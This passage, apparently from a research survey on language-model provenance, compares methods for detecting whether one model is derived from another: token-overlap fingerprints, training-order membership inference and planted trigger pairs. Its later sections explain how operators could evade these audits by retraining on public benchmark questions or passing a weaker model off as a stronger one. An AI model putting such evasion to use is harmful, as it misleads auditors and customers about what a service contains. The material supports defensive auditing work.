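Models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same text. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, measured how much models' 20 most likely next tokens overlapped on 250 prompts about facts, code and mathematics. Three Pythia models, which had the same training data but no shared weights, averaged an overlap of 0.48. Three fine-tuned models averaged only 0.39 with their own base models. Models with no known relationship averaged 0.22.

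Part of the difference comes from tokens that a model favours whatever the prompt. After Wu and colleagues corrected for these, the figures were 0.35 for shared data and 0.33 for shared weights. With three pairs in each group, this is effectively a tie, but even a tie is a problem for anyone who treats similar answers as proof of copying. RWKV, a model from another organisation with a different design, was trained on the same collection of text as the Pythia models and was as similar to them as they were to one another.

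Distillation causes a similar confusion. DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model, and Wu and colleagues tried to identify the base of five of them. The correct base was always among the two closest candidates but was the closest only once. For the model built on Qwen2.5-14B, the closest candidate was another R1 distillation, built on a different Qwen model. Training on R1's answers may have made these two models alike, though their bases were also related.

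Stemma's benchmark doesn't show whether its test has the same weakness. Its six distilled models all started from the weights of their group's base model, so Zhang and colleagues correctly count them as descendants. The harder case is a model with unrelated weights that was trained on the source's answers, because it might pick up the source's mistakes along with its knowledge.

An investigator can partly address this by choosing controls that share the source's training data or were trained on its answers. If the suspect agrees with the source much more than these controls do, shared training data becomes a less likely explanation. But such controls may not exist, and developers often don't disclose their data.

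Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer a stronger reply in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They also found that separately trained models can behave more alike than a model and its derivative, so they look for traces of the order in which the source model was trained on its data. Developers normally shuffle the data at random, and a model tends to memorize the later examples slightly better, so its derivatives should also assign those examples slightly higher probabilities. A model trained separately on exactly the same texts shouldn't show this pattern, because it was trained on them in a different order.

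The investigator measures the correlation between each example's position in training and the probability that the suspect assigns to it. Even a small correlation is strong evidence when there are many examples. With 100,000 examples, a correlation of 0.02 is about 6.3 standard deviations above zero, which would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with one to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million. These p-values are exact without any control models, because the random shuffle ensures that an independent model has no connection to the order.

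To run the test, the owner must have kept the training data in the order used for training, and needs the suspect model's probabilities or enough repeated answers to estimate them. A low p-value alone wouldn't prove that anyone copied the weights, because the test rules out only independence, and a model distilled from the source's answers isn't independent of the source's training run either.

### Relatives that answer differently

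Heavy fine-tuning can hide a real relationship. In two benchmarks from Nikolić and colleagues, the true parent's answers were the closest match for 93% and 89% of the derived models. Qiu and colleagues found that resemblance also fades with each generation of fine-tuning, with a model less similar to its grandparent than to its parent. Comparing the meaning of answers separated grandparents from unrelated models better than comparing tokens did.

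A failed match therefore doesn't clear a service. An investigator could try again with questions far from the service's speciality, as they would when looking for a text watermark. If the weights become available, comparing them directly is much more reliable, as AWM's results after long further training show.

An operator may also change the answers deliberately. Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their methods against an operator trying to avoid detection. Stemma is especially vulnerable because MMLU is public, and an operator could train the model to answer such questions differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest using several datasets or private questions instead.

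### Imitated answers

An operator can also cause the opposite error. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* found that a weaker model can pass as a stronger one, so a service that falsely advertises a well-known model might match that model without containing any of its weights.

A calculation in the same study suggests that a smaller model can't imitate a larger one on every possible question. Successful imitation depends on auditors asking few questions and checking the answers with simple tools. An auditor can make imitation harder by asking more questions on more varied subjects, keeping them private and replacing them between tests. These measures also make an audit more expensive, since the auditor pays for every answer.

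An owner who had put secret trigger pairs into the model could also check for them. An operator who only imitates the model's ordinary answers has no reason to reproduce a fixed response to a prompt they have never seen.
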